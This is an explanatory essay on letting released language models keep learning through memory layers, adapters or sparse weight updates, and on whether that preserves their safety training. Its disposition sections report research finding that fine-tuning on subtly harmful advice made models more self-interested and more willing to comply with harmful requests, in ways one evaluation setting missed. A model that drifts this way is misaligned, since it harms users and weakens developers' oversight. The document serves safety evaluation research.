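# Confining a Language Model's Post-Release Learning to Memory Layers, Adapters and Sparse Parameters

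## How a released model can go on learning, and the case for confining it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training it on a large amount of text. The developer then usually freezes the weights and releases the model. After that, what a user explains in one conversation is not available to the model in the next unless an outside system has saved it.

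Such a model lacks continual learning, which the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence. One family of methods for adding it keeps nearly all of the released weights (the core weights) fixed and stores new learning in a small reserved set (the module). The module may be a table of memory entries, a low-rank adapter (a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to an existing matrix), an added expert (one of several parallel sub-networks) or a chosen subset of the existing weights. Models that learn this way often lose less of their existing knowledge. Whether they also keep their refusals and values is a separate question, and it matters more for safety.

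### Weights, activations and the transformer block

A model's weights stay the same from one question to the next, while its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, differ with every text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each block then does two things to these vectors. Its attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. Its feed-forward layer works on each token separately, multiplying the vector by large matrices of weights with a non-linear step in between. Both layers add their output to the vector they received. Leaving out some rescaling, a block computes:

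h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The running vector h is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a change in what one layer adds can affect every layer after it. After the last layer, the model converts h into a probability for each possible next token.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly small model with 1.3 billion weights and 22 layers. A single feed-forward layer has about 50 million weights, and the model uses all of them to process every token, whatever the subject of the text.

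### Where refusals come from

At each step, the training program measures how wrong the model's predictions are on a batch of text (the loss), calculates which way to move each weight to reduce that loss, and moves all the weights a little. The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, uses general text and produces a base model, which continues a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests.

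Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower material. Developers fine-tune a base model extensively before release, in a stage called post-training. They train the model on example conversations that show how an assistant should reply. Then they have human raters or another model score its answers, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model's refusal to help build a bomb, its polite tone and its readiness to accept correction come largely from post-training. This stage ordinarily adjusts the same matrices that already hold the model's knowledge of grammar and geography, rather than adding a separate component for values.

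### Learning after release

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists several ways a deployed system can carry lessons forward: stored memory, an agent's revisions to its own instructions, and updates to the weights. Stored memory and revised instructions leave the weights unchanged and fall short of what many people want. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares them to a saxophone class in which each student plays for one session, writes down advice and hands it to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Some companies are working on weight updates instead. Jessy Lin, the lead author of the sparse memory paper, has co-founded a start-up called Engram, which aims to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes the founders' goal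 as a world where everyone has their own model that is always training.

There is no public evidence that any frontier model (one of the most capable on general release) yet updates its own weights from use. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026), a commentary of 27 November on an experimental model that adjusts its own weights, still described language models as normally trained and then frozen. Developers do issue new weights themselves, sometimes under the same product name (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*).

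### Catastrophic forgetting

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities or behaviour when it trains on new material. Lin and colleagues attribute it to developers optimising one set of weights for everything the model does throughout its life.

A little mathematics shows why sharing does the damage. Suppose the weights w sit at a point where the loss on the old material, L, is as low as it can be nearby. An update moves them by d. The old loss is then approximately

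L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ½ dᵀHd

where H is a matrix that records how steeply the old loss curves in each direction. Movement along a flat direction costs almost nothing, while the same movement along a steep one can ruin an old skill. The training program computes d from the new material alone, which carries no information about H. If two skills depended on entirely separate weights, learning one would leave the other intact. In an ordinary transformer they overlap heavily, and an update large enough to teach something new will usually disturb weights on which something old depends.

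A model can quickly lose old knowledge as it learns new facts. Lin and colleagues taught their model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a different set of general-knowledge questions, and scored how far its answers overlapped with the reference answers. The score fell by 89% when training could change every weight, by 71% with low-rank adapters, and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which changes only the memory entries that the new material uses heavily and general text uses rarely. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods. These results are the best-known evidence for confinement, but they only cover the loss of knowledge. The experiment began from a base model, which had no refusals from post-training to lose.

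The oldest alternative to confinement is replay, in which the developer mixes samples of earlier material into each new round of training. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that companies use such mixtures today. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, wrote a series of tasks into one model and measured how much of the first task it retained after five later updates. Replay raised retention from 19.3% to 84.8%. But the stock of old material grows as the model learns more, and Lin and colleagues add that models now go through so many rounds of pretraining and post-training that it has become hard to decide what to replay. Another approach penalises changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks, which amounts to estimating the steep directions of H and avoiding them. Confinement, the simplest approach, keeps most weights fixed.

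### Two kinds of locality

People who call an update "local" may mean either of two things.

An update has parameter locality if it changes only a small, known set of weights. Similarly, an electrician who replaces one switch in a house knows which part is new and leaves the rest unchanged.

An update has behavioural locality if it changes outputs only on inputs related to the new material. In the house, this would mean that only the cupboard light works differently. Replacing the main switch also changes only one part, but it can affect every room.

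The same gap exists in a model, because its output depends on the input, the core weights and the module. Freezing the core weights fixes the output for a given input only if the module has no significant effect on it. How often the module acts depends on its design. A standard low-rank adapter acts on every token that passes through its layer, while a memory entry acts only on the tokens that retrieve it. This gives some structural reason to expect behavioural locality from memory entries, but doesn't guarantee it.

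### Dispositions and how to measure them

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. A pharmacist who will not sell morphine without a prescription has one, and it governs how she deals with strangers, regular customers and friends with a persuasive excuse. Her knowledge that the shop closes at six is a stored fact, and it affects far fewer of her decisions. Kaplan uses "disposition" in much this sense for language models, with refusing dangerous requests and accepting shutdown among the examples, and holds that safety training installs them.

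Researchers most often measure one such disposition, the refusal of harmful requests, by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. A model that complies with 7 out of 35 requests has an attack success rate of 20%. Researchers measure the rate before and after an update and treat an increase as a sign that the update weakened the model's tendency to refuse.

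Kaplan's own set of harmful requests has only 35 questions, drawn from a standard collection called HarmBench, so a single changed answer moves the refusal rate by almost three percentage points. Models also answer differently each time, so Kaplan first compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. The refusal rate also doesn't cover the rest of a model's character. Kaplan tested separately whether models would pass up chances to expand their own resources and whether they would accept being stopped, because in a preliminary run particular traits had changed while the average over seven traits had not.

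A model can also change while its score stays steady. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. The model can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. But its activations had been shifting as the harmful share grew, and with reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse. An attack success rate measured in only one setting could therefore miss a change that appears in another.

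### The argument for confinement

The hope that confined learning is safe learning rests on an argument with three premises:

1. New learning changes only the module.
2. Behaviour unrelated to the new material therefore stays as it was.
3. The trained values are part of that behaviour, and the module acquires no values of its own.

So the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches what its developers intended, survives the update. The following sections test each premise against experimental results.

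Current safety practice assumes that a model doesn't change after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle as "Train → Freeze → Evaluate → Deploy". The abstract of a conference keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), warns that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static base model. If the case for confining learning holds, a developer could test a model thoroughly once and then let it learn for years. Otherwise, every update would need fresh safety tests, and a model that learned from each conversation would need them constantly.

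The easiest claim to secure is that new learning changes only the module, since engineers decide which weights the training program may alter and can compare the files afterwards. Liu and colleagues took this close to its limit with a method for models whose developers have compressed each weight to a 4-bit code. Many slightly different values round to the same code, and the method stores new facts in these small differences. Rounding the updated weights gives exactly the released codes, and the update is a separate file that an operator can remove by subtraction. They wrote between 83% and 99% of a collection of real facts into published models this way.

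Confining the updates has considerable practical benefits. Liu and colleagues argue that continual learning is limited most by "loss of certification", since benchmark reports, red-team reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights. Their method ensures that this set can always be recovered. Users interact with the released model plus the update, which is a different function, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the earlier tests apply to it.

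Their measurements support this caution. Over a full cycle of updates, the model lost 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense. It lost 8.2 of those points after the first task alone, when the stored codes still matched the release. An ability with no evident connection to the new facts declined despite very strict parameter locality. HellaSwag does not measure refusals, but the result shows that it is unsafe to infer unchanged behaviour from unchanged weights without testing.

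The claim that the module acquires no values is harder to defend in general than for a list of product codes or a software manual, where it has some intuitive support. Training reduces the loss on whatever text it receives, using the same procedure for facts and conduct. Liu and colleagues say that nothing in their method's geometry is specific to facts, so the same slack could in principle hold a changed behaviour. Material that is not about values can also change them. In Kaplan's experiments, fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, far more than fine-tuning on correct advice did.

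Confined learning could still preserve alignment if one of the premises turned out false. An update might remove some of a model's common sense without affecting its refusals, or a module might pick up a habit too weak to matter. But the developer would then have to measure the updated model's behaviour to establish that its alignment had survived, because they couldn't infer this from the list of changed weights.

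## Memory layers and sparse memory fine-tuning

A memory layer is a large table of slots, and the model reads only a few of them for each token. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model reads it, and a value, which is the vector it contributes. The layer usually replaces the feed-forward layer in one or a few of the transformer's blocks.

### How a lookup works

An attention layer also matches queries against keys, but it computes its keys and values afresh from each text, whereas those of a memory layer are weights. For each token, the layer takes the token's vector x and does the following:

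1. It multiplies x by a matrix to produce a query, q.
2. It takes the dot product of q with the keys and keeps the k slots with the highest scores (often 32).
3. It applies the softmax function, which turns those k scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each of the k values by its weight and adds them up.
5. It computes a gate from x, which scales each component of the sum up or down, and adds the result to the residual stream.

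If I is the set of chosen slots, and slot i has key Kᵢ and value Vᵢ, then:

sᵢ = exp(q·Kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·Kⱼ), with j running over I

y = Σᵢ sᵢVᵢ

output = W₂ᵀ(y ⊙ silu(W₁ᵀx))

The symbol ⊙ denotes component-by-component multiplication of two vectors. The function silu(z) = z·sigmoid(z) is near zero when z is strongly negative and near z when z is large and positive, so the token's own vector can reduce parts of the memory's output to nearly zero.

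If k is 3 and the best slots score 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output consists mostly of the top slot's value. The other slots contribute nothing, so training on this token can change only the values in the three selected slots.

Most memory layers run several lookups, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own queries and keys, but all heads share one set of values.

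### Searching a million slots

Comparing every token's query with a million keys would be far too slow. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, solved this by building each key from two halves. The layer stores two lists of, say, 1,024 half-keys. Joining half-key aᵢ from one list to half-key bⱼ from the other gives the key of slot (i, j), so 2,048 stored half-keys are enough for 1,048,576 slots. The layer also splits the query into halves, q₁ and q₂, and the score of a slot is then a sum:

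score(i, j) = q₁·aᵢ + q₂·bⱼ

The layer finds the 32 best half-keys in each list, forms the 1,024 possible pairs, and keeps the 32 pairs with the highest sums.

This shortcut always finds the true top 32 slots. If aᵢ is not among the 32 best in its list, then 32 other half-keys score higher, and joining each of them to bⱼ gives a slot that scores higher than (i, j). The computation grows roughly with the square root of the number of slots. Lample and colleagues estimate that the shortcut reduces computation about a thousandfold for a table of this size.

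Product keys also affect later learning. Each half-key belongs to 1,024 slots, so changing one would alter when the model reads each of those slots. Lin and colleagues avoid this by training only the values.

### From extra capacity to continual learning

Memory layers began as a way to make models larger with little extra computation. In Lample and colleagues' experiments, a 12-layer transformer with one memory layer predicted news text slightly better than a 24-layer transformer without one, and ran twice as fast.

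Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, scaled the design to 128 billion memory weights and had three layers share one table. The gains were largest on factual questions. A model with 1.3 billion ordinary weights answered 7.8% of NaturalQuestions correctly without a memory, 13.7% with a million memory slots and 20.8% with 64 million. Replacing more than three feed-forward layers made the model worse, so the table could not substitute for all of them. Berges and colleagues hoped that sparse updates would also reduce forgetting and allow continual learning, which several of them later tested with Lin.

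### Choosing which slots to train

A model can read from a thousand to a million memory slots while processing a single batch of training text. Some of these slots help with grammar or other general tasks, and changing them can damage how the model handles unrelated text. Lin and colleagues found that training every slot the model reads for a batch still causes catastrophic forgetting.

Their remedy, sparse memory fine-tuning, borrows a formula from document search called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A word says a lot about a document if it is common there and rare elsewhere. Lin and colleagues apply the same idea to slots and batches:

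score(i) = c(i) / Σⱼ c(j) × ln[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads slot i, |B| is the number of background batches, and n(i) is the number of those that read slot i at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 random batches of general web text as the background.

Suppose a batch teaches the model that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna, and it makes 1,000 reads. One slot, which helps with ordinary sentence structure, gets 40 of the reads and appears in 900 of the 1,000 background batches, so it scores 0.04 × ln(1001/901), or about 0.004. Another slot, which responds to British sitcoms, gets only 10 reads but appears in just 4 background batches, so it scores 0.01 × ln(1001/5), or about 0.053. The sitcom slot ranks far higher, so the training program changes it and not the grammar slot. The program trains only the top t slots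 in this ranking, but every slot that the batch reads still contributes to the model's output.

The background text determines what the rule protects. When Lin and colleagues used the TriviaQA training questions as the background, the model learned slightly less and forgot significantly more. Using NaturalQuestions worked about as well as using web text. To protect an assistant's behavior, a developer would presumably need to include conversations that show it, since web text contains few of them.

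Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, proposed a different score, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

score(i) = p(i) × ln[p(i) / b(i)]

Here p(i) is slot i's share of the reads in the current batch and b(i) is its share in the background. Goyal and colleagues estimated b(i) from the number of background batches that read the slot. The same four researchers later counted every background read instead (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*).

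With this later version, the two rules can disagree sharply. If every background batch reads a slot, even only a few times, TF-IDF scores it zero, however heavily the current batch uses it. If that slot makes up 0.1% of background reads and 4% of the current batch's reads, its KL score is 0.04 × ln 40, or about 0.15, and the training program will probably change it.

### Learning facts and documents

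Lin and colleagues used a model with a memory layer in place of the feed-forward layer in block 12 of 22. The layer's table has a million slots, each with a value of 1,024 numbers, and every token reads 32 slots for each of four heads. To teach a single fact, they trained the 500 top-ranked slots, or about half a million weights. In this experiment, described earlier, sparse memory fine-tuning lowered the NaturalQuestions score by 11%, while low-rank adapters lowered it by 71%.

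Those percentages start from a low base, so a small absolute change appears as a large percentage. The ordinary version of the model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions in runs where the learning rate was apparently too low to teach it anything.

The methods also used different optimisers, the procedures that use the calculated error to update the weights. Lin and colleagues trained the sparse memory model with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient. They used AdamW for the other methods, which also carries over momentum from earlier steps and steadily shrinks the weights. They report that the sparse memory model forgot less than the others even when every method used AdamW, and that training it with SGD instead reduced forgetting further.

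SGD also reduced forgetting in the other methods, but they learned less. The best adapter run with SGD scored 0.58 on the taught facts, while sparse memory scored above 0.7. The adapter run's NaturalQuestions score fell by about a third, to 0.09. The choice of optimiser therefore explains part of the gap between 71% and 11%, but sparse memory still did better.

A method can also forget less simply because it learns less. To check for this, Lin and colleagues varied learning rates, the adapters' rank and the number of trained slots (from 25 to 1,000), and plotted learning against forgetting. Sparse memory gave the better trade-off across the range.

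They then tried a stream of documents. They took the Wikipedia pages behind 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and split them into 1,824 passages. For each passage they generated varied study material and trained on it before moving to the next, updating 10,000 slots per step. Full fine-tuning and adapters worked much better with this richer material than with isolated facts, and matched sparse memory on the questions, but they still made the model forget much more of what it had known before.

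Much of the benefit depends on which slots are trained, so confining the update to the memory layer was not enough on its own. Training every slot read by a batch taught the model about as much as training the top 500, but caused more forgetting. Picking the 500 slots with the most reads, without regard to the background, also caused more forgetting. With only 50 slots, ignoring the background made both learning and forgetting noticeably worse.

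Lin and colleagues also looked at how many slots a fact occupies. A model can use its new learning to answer a question only if it reads at least one slot that training changed. They defined a fact's core set as the slots the model reads for both the question and every training paraphrase, and found that it typically contains 100 to 500 slots. Training can succeed with far fewer. The *Rising Damp* fact had a core set of 169 slots, but training 25 slots per step was enough for the model to answer correctly. The core slots often clustered at the boundaries of names.

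### Adding memory to an existing model

Lin and colleagues pretrained their model with a memory layer, but most published models don't have one. The University of Michigan team that proposed the KL rule tried adding one to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a chat model with about half a billion weights.

In their first attempt, Goyal and colleagues replaced three feed-forward layers with new memory layers. This damaged the model, so they first trained the new layers on general conversations to restore its fluency. The model then learned trivia quickly through sparse updates, while full fine-tuning taught it less and made it worse at school mathematics. With the KL rule, the model forgot slightly more than with TF-IDF in one setting and did better in another. This is weak evidence, since Goyal and colleagues report the results only as curves and name different training tasks in different places.

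Their second study, by Gupta and colleagues, is more careful. It compares replacing three feed-forward layers with keeping them and adding a memory branch alongside:

FeedForward(h) + α × Memory(h)

The scale α starts at 0.01, so the branch has little effect at first. Each memory layer had 16,384 slots. Gupta and colleagues prepared these layers on 50,000 general assistant replies, then trained at most 512 slots per layer at each step on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a four-option medical exam. They measured forgetting by accuracy on TriviaQA and perplexity on Wikipedia text, where higher perplexity means worse prediction.

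| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | Wikipedia perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Added memory, KL | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Added memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Replaced layers, KL | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Replaced layers, TF-IDF | 35.5% | 16.5 | 20.7% |
| Low-rank adapters | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

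Added memory with the KL rule gained 2.5 points on the medical exam and lost almost nothing elsewhere. Low-rank adapters gained 4.6 points and full fine-tuning 5.4, but both clearly worsened the model's general knowledge and its prediction of ordinary text. Replacing the feed-forward layers with memory was worse than adding memory on both measures of forgetting, because the released model relied on those layers and a new memory table, trained only briefly, could not replace them.

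The table also shows that low forgetting can accompany low learning. Added memory with TF-IDF caused almost no forgetting, but it raised the exam score by only 0.2 points. Training α as well increased that gain to 2.5 points, with a loss of 1.1 points on TriviaQA. Gupta and colleagues do not report how much an adapter would forget if its training stopped at the same 2.5-point gain. They also could not separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the preparatory training on assistant replies, which might explain why perplexity improved.

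These studies cover small models and mostly factual tasks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieving documents already works well for facts, and say that reasoning and coding are harder tests still to be done. The Qwen model had been post-trained, so further training could have weakened its refusals, but neither Michigan study measured them.

### N-gram tables in larger models

Some much larger models now include memory tables of a different design. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced one called Engram at the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. (Jessy Lin's start-up has the same name.) Engram uses a fixed formula, called a hash, to convert the last two or three tokens (an N-gram) into row numbers in the table, so it has no learned keys to search. A gate then compares the retrieved vector with the token's current vector and shrinks the memory's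 contribution if the two don't fit. This matters because the same words can mean different things and the hash sometimes sends unrelated N-grams to the same row.

Since the row numbers depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the rows in advance from cheaper memory. Cheng and colleagues found that keeping a table of 100 billion weights outside the main processors slowed the model by less than 3%. They also compared two models with 27 billion weights each, one with part of its expert weights moved into an Engram table. The table raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, from 57.4 to 60.4, and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, from 50.9 to 55.9.

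*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a large released model that has since adopted the design, with 196 billion Engram weights and 552 billion others. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set the Engram tables to zero, accuracy on PopQA, a test about obscure people and works, fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. They also found that the gate tends to open widest for rare names. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", it was between 0.20 and 0.26 on the pieces of "Pianoplayers" but only 0.035 on the "The" before it. This fits the assumption behind TF-IDF that rarely used slots hold more specific knowledge.

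Unlike product keys, fixed addresses also guarantee that the model processes a text exactly as it did before if nothing in the text reads a changed row, as Wu (2026) points out in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*. An operator can check whether a text reads a changed row without running the model.

The same property makes it easy to miss inputs that an update should affect. Two ways of asking about the same fact may read different rows. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, address this by generating several phrasings of each fact and working out what the memory would have to return for the model to give the new answer to all of them. They then choose changes to the rows by minimising:

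‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The matrix A records which rows the model reads for each phrasing, U contains the row changes uⱼ, and B contains the changes needed in the memory's output. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or common N-grams. This resembles TF-IDF, except that it penalizes changes to common rows more heavily instead of ruling them out.

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, each replacing a true fact with a false one. The edited model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of unseen paraphrases, while its score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the rows looked up at the end of the subject's name in each original prompt preserved unrelated facts equally well, but it worked on only 59.1% of the paraphrases. After 5,000 edits with Cai and colleagues' method, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six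 general language tests. Its score fell most on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Wu tested skills instead of isolated facts. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has a table of 51.2 billion weights and 125 billion other weights. Wu taught it to inflect words in seven languages in turn, including Navajo and Northern Sami, and the training changed only 0.21% of the table's rows. The model's final activations still shifted by 26% of their original size on general mathematics problems and by 15% on code. With a single low-rank adapter trained on all seven languages, the shifts were 97% and 39%. The table's effect on mathematics also levelled off after the first language, while the adapter's mostly kept growing. After the table was trained, the model's errors in predicting mathematics and code solutions hardly changed, and it still solved every coding problem it had solved before.

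The table was much less successful at preserving newly learned languages. With the table, the model learned the harder languages less well than with adapters, and its average loss on earlier languages rose by 0.305 as it learned later ones, about the same as with the single adapter (0.300). Training a new adapter for each language and merging it into the core weights limited the rise to 0.157. Wu attributes the table's problem to rows that several languages share. These results come from a single training run in which Wu trained every row the model read while processing the material, the approach that caused more forgetting in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Choosing which of these rows to train might reduce the interference, but Wu did not test this.

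## Low-rank adapters and sparse updates to existing weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the leading method for training a small module on top of frozen weights, partly because developers can attach an adapter to almost any model without the preparatory training that a new memory layer needs.

### How an adapter works

Most of a transformer's weights sit in large matrices. A layer with the matrix W turns an input vector x into Wx. With an adapter, W stays frozen and the layer computes:

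output = Wx + BAx

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the adapter has rank 8. Then A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many as the 16,777,216 in W.

The layer also multiplies BAx by a constant, usually written α/r, where r is the rank and the developer chooses α. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter has no effect at first.

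If aᵢ is the i-th row of A and bᵢ is the i-th column of B, then:

BAx = (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (a₈·x)b₈

Each term measures how far the input points along aᵢ and adds that amount of bᵢ to the output. The adapter can therefore change the output in only eight directions, but in practice it does so for every token, because every token's input has some component along at least one aᵢ. Training may make aᵢ·x small on unrelated text, but the adapter's structure doesn't guarantee this, whereas a memory slot outside the top k always contributes exactly zero.

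### Merged and detachable adapters

Since BA has the same shape as W, a developer can add the two and store the result as a single matrix. The merged model is no larger or slower than the original, but its weights differ from the released ones. An unmerged adapter is a small separate file, and removing it leaves the original model.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that one server can hold many adapters beside a single copy of the core weights and use them at the same time. A company could keep one adapter for contracts and another for customer support, and training the second would not overwrite the first. But the system must then choose an adapter for each request, and requests that use the support adapter don't benefit from the contracts adapter's training.

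### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) published the standard comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, and measured forgetting by its average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, and the best adapter, with rank 256, solved 22.4%. On the forgetting tests, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and the adapter 61.7%.

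The trade-off between learning and forgetting depended on the training material. When Biderman and colleagues trained on programming questions with answers instead of raw code, a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on programming problems and still forgot less. On mathematics questions, full fine-tuning gave a slightly better trade-off. Raising the rank generally made the model both learn more and forget more.

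Later work suggests that adapters learn less than full fine-tuning mainly when they run out of capacity. Thinking Machines tried ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, and they did so sooner the lower their rank. The adapters needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and they did much worse when attached only to the attention layers.

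A low-rank adapter may forget less than full fine-tuning even when it learns a task equally well. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six classification tasks with both methods until they reached equal accuracy. The adapters did less damage to the model's general language modelling, except at high learning rates, where they forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

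In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) mathematically analyzed a simplified network that learns two tasks in turn. Raising the adapter's rank improved learning of the second task only until the rank reached the number of dimensions that task needed. Beyond that point, a higher rank only increased forgetting of the first task.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) presents LaLoRA, which applies the kind of penalty described earlier to adapters. It uses a sample of older material to estimate which changes would do the most harm. Plain adapters lost a substantial part of their score on the older material, and the penalty prevented about four percentage points of that loss. A broader sample gave more protection, similar to how the choice of background text affects what sparse memory fine-tuning preserves.

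### Intruder dimensions

To find out how adapters cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of the input along the singular vector vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result along the singular vector uᵢ. The parts with the largest σᵢ have the most effect.

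After full fine-tuning, the leading singular vectors closely matched those of the original matrix, but after training with an adapter, some resembled none of the originals. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these vectors intruder dimensions and define them as having a cosine similarity below a threshold ε with every original singular vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An intruder is a mixture of many original directions. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the original directions has a similarity of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

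Shuttleworth and colleagues then weakened the largest intruder in each matrix. In a Llama model trained on mathematics with a rank-256 adapter, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause forgetting and that most of their strength is unnecessary for the new task.

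Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an adapter must be before an intruder appears. They multiply a trained adapter by a number s, so that s = 1 is the adapter as trained, and predict an intruder in a given layer once s exceeds:

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Here σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the adapter, γ is its scaling constant, and θ̄ is a threshold calculated from the singular values of W alone. If θ̄ is 3 and γσ₁(BA) is 2, the intruder appears when the adapter is scaled to 1.5 times its trained strength. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that none comes near the threshold.

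Across 18 adapters, the formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its layers does equally well, although it requires measuring the layers first. The formula was more useful for telling which layers of a trained adapter contained intruders. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time.

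Intruders also accumulate when adapters are merged one after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next. The model forgot earlier tasks faster than it did with full fine-tuning. The lowest ranks did worst, although low ranks usually forget least in a single round of training. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore recommend keeping adapters separate. Merging can still work better than training one adapter on everything, as it did in Wu's experiment with seven languages.

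### Why adapters forget more than sparse memory

LoRA's reputation for low forgetting comes from comparisons with full fine-tuning. In the trivia experiment by Lin and colleagues, adapters forgot far more than sparse memory did. Lin and colleagues trained the same adapter matrices, A and B, on a thousand facts in turn, so each new fact changed weights that affected every answer, including answers about earlier facts.

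In the medical-exam experiment by Gupta and colleagues, adapters forgot more than memory layers even though they had fewer trainable weights, about 9 million compared with about 44 million. But each training step could change all 9 million adapter weights and at most 1.38 million memory weights. Gupta and colleagues consider this a plausible reason why the memory layers forgot less, and note that the gap probably depends on how many of the model's matrices have adapters.

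### Training a subset of the existing weights

A developer can also add nothing to the model and train a chosen subset of its existing weights. The training program computes the gradient g as usual and multiplies it by a mask m, which is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the rest:

w ← w − η(m ⊙ g)

where η is the learning rate. The result is a sparse update, which is quite different from a low-rank one. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix affects 0.02% of its entries, yet the change can have the full rank of 4,096. A rank-1 adapter has only 8,192 trainable numbers but can change all 16.8 million entries.

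The hard part of a sparse update is choosing which weights to train. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) describes two common rules, which are training the weights with the largest gradients, because they matter most to the new task, or training those that mattered least to the original model. The first rule may overwrite something important to the original model, and the second may select weights that don't help with the new task either. The paper reports that large gradients tend to occur on small weights, so training the smallest weights partly satisfies both rules.

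*From Parameters to Data* (2026) instead trains only the 10% of attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that respond most to the new task. This caused much less forgetting than either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Full fine-tuning on the same examples lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge exam from 74.2 to 56.3.

### Sparse changes from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often seems to produce sparse updates even without a mask restricting which weights can change. This part of post-training rewards high-scoring answers, usually the model's own, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers.

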